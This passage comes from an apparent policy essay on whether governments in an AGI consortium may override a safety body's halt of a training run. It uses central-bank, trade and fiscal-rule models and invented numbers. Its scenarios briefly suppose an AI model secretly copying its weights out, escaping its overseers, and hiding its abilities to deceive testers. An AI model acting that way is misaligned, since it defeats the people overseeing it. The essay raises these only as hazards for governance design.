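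If overruling the central banker carries no penalty, the banker's strictness makes no difference, and firms and unions expect high inflation again. If overruling is impossible, the country gets too little help in slumps. The best penalty lies somewhere in between. *Why Do Institutions Matter?* (Lohmann, 2003) describes it as "just low enough" that incurring it is sometimes worthwhile and "just high enough" that it is not always so.

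Mihov and Sibert (2002), in *Credibility and Flexibility with Monetary Policy Committees*, object that the government would have to pick the banker's exact preferences and the exact cost of an override, which they find implausible. They also doubt that anyone can define an emergency precisely. For example, the British Treasury may instruct the Bank of England in "extreme economic circumstances", and an opportunistic government could claim that ordinary circumstances were extreme.

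In a consortium, the safety body would be in the strict banker's position. If Lohmann's model carries over, the safety body will order the halts it wants when governments object only mildly, and soften them when governments badly want to continue. But a bank can move an interest rate by a quarter of a point, while a halt is closer to all or nothing. The safety body could compromise by letting a run continue at half the computing power or without internet access. If no such compromise made the run safe enough, it would have to choose between dropping the halt and having the governments overrule it.

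### When governments can leave

In Lohmann's model, the government can overrule its central banker but cannot abandon the arrangement. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, add the possibility that an agreement collapses. In their model, two countries have agreed to keep trade barriers low, and domestic pressure for protection rises and falls unpredictably. In each period a government can comply, use an escape clause and pay a set penalty, or cheat and end cooperation for good.

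A government complies when it would gain less from raising trade barriers than the penalty would cost. Under more pressure, it pays the penalty, raises barriers for one period and then returns to the agreement. If the penalty is too high, a government under severe pressure will abandon the agreement rather than pay. Severe pressure comes sooner or later, so the agreement eventually breaks down. If the penalty is too low, governments pay it constantly to raise barriers, and the agreement achieves little.

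The highest penalty that governments will accept for an override depends on how much they value future cooperation. When a project is close to AGI, a government that expects the race to be over within a year may see little use in the consortium afterwards. The highest penalty it will accept may therefore fall just when the safety body needs protection most.

Evidence from trade offers some support for the model. Countries used the formal escape clause in GATT, the earlier trade agreement, only 150 times between 1950 and 1994, partly because exporters could demand compensation or retaliate. They used its antidumping clause, which allowed exporters neither response, more than 2,000 times from 1970. Negotiators later made the escape clause easier to use by barring retaliation for the first three years. If the consequences of using an override are too severe, governments will probably look for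 another clause that does the same job with milder consequences, so drafters have to check the whole treaty for one.

Another example is Europe's system of semi-fixed exchange rates, whose members grew less tolerant of changes in the agreed rates as they moved toward a single currency. Britain and Italy left in 1992, though both had other reasons to leave. Rosendorff and Milner don't test their model systematically on either case.

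They also note that several arms control treaties, including most of the SALT agreements on nuclear weapons, have no clause for temporary suspension, although some allow withdrawal with notice. They say this is because domestic pressure on arms policy is steadier than on trade. States may also avoid such clauses because they can't trust a rival to give up weapons it built during a suspension. An AGI treaty would have the same trust problem, but pressure on its members could change as quickly as it does in trade, because a rival's breakthrough could alter a government's view in a week.

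Budget rules are a closer parallel to a veto held by a safety body that can't force anyone to obey. By 2015, 92 countries had such rules, up from seven in 1990, but governments kept within the limits only about half the time, according to IMF figures. In *Fiscal Rules and Discretion Under Limited Enforcement*, Halac and Yared (2022) ask what rule works best when a government is biased toward spending now, knows more than the public about how much it needs the money, and faces limited penalties that also hurt the public.

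Under certain assumptions about the shocks, the best rule sets a looser limit than society would choose if it could enforce the limit perfectly, and it imposes the largest available penalty for any breach. Small penalties for small breaches are wasteful. If penalties are weak and severe shocks are rare, the best rule is one that the government will sometimes break. If severe shocks become more likely, the limit should be looser, because society would otherwise have to impose damaging penalties too often.

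For a safety veto, this suggests reserving binding halts for hazards serious enough that governments would usually accept them, and making every override equally hard. Halac and Yared favor the largest penalty available, whereas Rosendorff and Milner favor a moderate one. They differ mostly because the government in Halac and Yared's budget model can break the limit but can't quit. Consortium members can quit, so the most useful penalty for an override is probably just below the level that would make them leave.

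Halac and Yared also consider rules that nobody outside the government enforces. Under these rules, the penalty for a breach is a period of overspending. The equivalent in an AGI project would be a few months in which governments ignored the safety body. A country can recover from a few years of excessive deficits, but the project could train its most dangerous model in those few months.

### An example with invented numbers

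Suppose the governments would comply with 70% of halts whether or not the treaty allowed an override. In another 20%, the middle cases, they would override the halt if allowed to and otherwise accept it. In the remaining 10%, the extreme cases, they would override the halt if allowed to and otherwise break up the project. A halt that holds scores 10, an override 0 and a break-up −50.

Absolute veto: 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4

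Override allowed: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

Allowing an override loses 10 points in each middle case and saves 50 in each extreme one. The absolute veto is therefore better only if middle cases are more than five times as common as extreme ones, and here they are only twice as common.

| Change to the example | Absolute veto | Override allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 7 |
| 25% middle cases, 5% extreme | 7 | 7 |
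| 27% middle cases, 3% extreme | 8.2 | 7 |
| 10% middle cases, 20% extreme | −2 | 7 |
| A break-up scores −20 | 7 | 7 |
| A break-up scores −100 | −1 | 7 |

Nobody knows what share of disputed halts falls into each group. People who think governments are mostly bluffing when they threaten to leave will put nearly all of them in the middle group and prefer an absolute veto. People who think a great power will never let experts stop it in a race will put many more in the extreme group. Governments also have a reason to make middle cases look extreme, because a convincing threat to leave strengthens the argument for an override.

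Which rule works better also depends on the number of halts. The first halt has a 90% chance of holding under an absolute veto and a 70% chance if governments can override it. But under an absolute veto, each halt also carries a 10% chance of a break-up, which ends the veto for good. If the cases are independent, the fourth halt has only a 66% chance of holding under an absolute veto, because the project may already have collapsed, compared with 70% if governments can override. Over seven halts, an absolute veto stops the work 4.7 times on average, and a veto with an override 4.9 times. An absolute veto therefore suits a project likely to have two or three serious halts better than one likely to have ten.

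So far the example assumes that nothing deters an override. If votes, waiting periods and published reasons deterred half the middle cases and none of the extreme ones, the score for the override rule would rise from 7 to 8. If drafters then made overrides harder until the halt held in all the middle cases, but three in ten of the extreme cases led to a break-up, the score would be 7.5. Making an override impossible creates an absolute veto, which scores 4. The best level of difficulty is somewhere in the middle, as in Lohmann's model.

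### Where the comparison with central banks breaks down

Unlike an inflation mistake, a wrong override of an AGI halt may be irreversible, so scoring an override as 0 may be too high. Suppose an override scores −15 on average, because a few end in disaster. A break-up should then score −65, since a government that leaves will presumably resume the same run. Both rules now score 2.5. If the average harm is 30 instead, the absolute veto scores 1 and the override rule −2. The absolute veto scores higher once the average harm exceeds 15, because the dangerous run goes ahead in 10% of cases under it and in 30% when governments can override. Overrides of mistaken halts lower the average harm, so the result also depends on how many halts are false alarms.

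A safety body that expects to be overruled might distort its findings, which is harder to detect than a banker giving way on an interest rate that everyone can see. Suppose the body thinks a run has a 6% chance of causing a disaster and would halt anything above 2%, but knows that governments will overrule it unless the chance exceeds 10%. If it gives way as the banker does, it will let the run continue. It might also report 2% to make that decision look consistent, and legislators would lose an honest estimate as well as the halt. Or it might report 12% to make the halt hold, and after a few such reports governments would discount all its numbers.

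One remedy is to have a separate team seal its estimate before the safety body decides whether to halt the run. The safety body could then give way but announce that it considers the run too risky and does not expect a halt to hold. This would embarrass everyone, but it would preserve the evidence.

Geraats identifies a related temptation for central banks to hide the reasons for their decisions. If a government can't see the economic shocks behind a decision, it can't tell whether the bank is being strict or responding to a real problem, so it hesitates to interfere. A bank can gain some independence this way even if the government faces no penalty for overruling it. Geraats's example is the US Federal Reserve, which changed its methods in October 1979. The change hid the Fed's intentions and helped keep Congress from interfering while it brought inflation down.

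A safety body that governments could overrule might likewise prefer test results that ministers found hard to interpret. An absolute veto would remove that incentive. Geraats recommends that countries make their central banks independent before demanding openness about economic information, and the same order might suit a safety body. But being vague about its own standards would not help the body, because in her model uncertainty about a central bank's aims reduces the bank's freedom.

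Governments may also misjudge the hazard. Ministers can see unemployment in a slump, but they can't see the chance that a model will escape its overseers. They will have intelligence reports about a rival, which may be exaggerated. They would override when they were most afraid of losing, and those could easily be the most dangerous moments, because faster progress raises both the fear and the hazard. In Lohmann's model the banker should give way when shocks are large, but in an AGI project those might be the times when the safety body should maintain the halt.

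The safety body can also misjudge the governments. Geraats notes that overrides could occur in her model if the bank were uncertain about what the government wanted. A safety body would have to guess what would lead nine governments to override it, and any of those governments could change at the next election.

A government suffers for using an override only if someone punishes it, a penalty Lohmann calls an audience cost. Voters can remove a government but rarely follow the details, while experts can tell a justified exception from an excuse but have little power. She thinks international organizations often perform poorly because they lack an audience that is both informed and powerful. The IMF, for example, lends on conditions that borrowers regularly fail to meet.

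Members of Europe's exchange-rate system could punish one another on unrelated issues, which gave the rules some force, but a small state in an AGI consortium might not dare to punish the US. The project's own scientists, who could resign, and national legislators, who could cut its funding, might be the most reliable check on overrides. If neither group reacted, requiring a supermajority and written reasons would do little to protect a halt.

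### One combined rule in three situations

A rule for nine founding states could combine several limits. An override needs two thirds of the votes by share and the support of six states. It can't take effect until 30 days after the halt. Each government that votes for it must sign written reasons that answer the safety body's reasons. The override covers only the halted run and expires after 60 days unless the same majorities renew it.

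German engineers call a part designed to break first, so that the rest of the machine survives, a *Sollbruchstelle*. Lohmann recommends building such parts into institutions. An override that covers one run and then expires could be one, because it would give way under pressure and leave the treaty intact.

Economic theory gives some support to the voting threshold. In a model of public borrowing, *Mechanisms for the Control of Fiscal Deficits* finds that requiring a supermajority for a deficit can do better than either a strict rule or no rule under certain conditions. But the voters in that model know how badly the country needs the money, while consortium members would often be guessing about the hazard.

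The safety body might halt a run over a false alarm, such as logs suggesting that the model copied its own weights to an outside server. If a second team finds on day 12 that the engineers' backup program made the copy, the safety body can lift the halt without a vote. If it refused out of pride, the governments could override it on day 30 and easily explain their reasons in writing. The waiting period gives the second team time to investigate and delays the project by at most 30 days.

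The rule works less well if the investigation takes 50 days. Governments would have to vote on day 30 without an answer, or wait. If they overrode the halt, the expiry date would require them to reconsider on day 90, when they would know the result. Frequent false alarms would do more lasting damage, because governments might start overriding halts out of habit, with officials copying the written reasons from the last case.

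If the model has learned to hide its abilities during tests and the nearest rival is 18 months behind, the halt would probably hold. The waiting period would use up only about a twentieth of the lead. The US might want to resume to earn some revenue, but it would need the support of five other states, and most of them would have little reason to hurry. Any government that voted yes would also have to sign an explanation of why money mattered more than a model that deceives its testers. The required number of states would matter most, because the US has a large share of the votes.

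The danger in this case is that governments could keep voting until an override passes, because the rule doesn't limit how often they can vote. Suppose the repair takes 14 months and each monthly vote has a 10% chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes is 77%. If the treaty required 90 days between votes unless new evidence appeared, there would be time for only five votes, and the chance would fall to 41%. The expiry date would help only after a vote had passed.

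If the safety body halts a run over a real hazard while a rival is two months behind, a 30-day wait before an override would use up half the lead. The governments would probably vote to override as soon as they could. Requiring a minimum number of states to agree would add little protection, because all nine would fear the same rival. The written reasons for the override would rest on intelligence that some of the states couldn't read. A run that resumed on day 30 might finish before the override expired.

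Under an absolute veto, the US might leave and take its data centers. If the treaty required three months' notice and the US respected it, the run would stay stopped for 90 days instead of 30. But the rival would catch up around day 60, so the US would have a strong reason to ignore the notice period. After leaving, it would resume the run outside the project, where the safety body could neither inspect the model nor halt it again. Under the combined rule, the safety body would still oversee the run, and the 30 days might be long enough to add monitoring or to show the rival the evidence.

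An override might be the right decision here if finishing first would persuade the rival to stop or give the project a way to defend against the rival's model. If the rival would carry on anyway, the override would only add a second dangerous run. The governments should therefore explain in their written reasons what they expect the rival to do once the project has finished.
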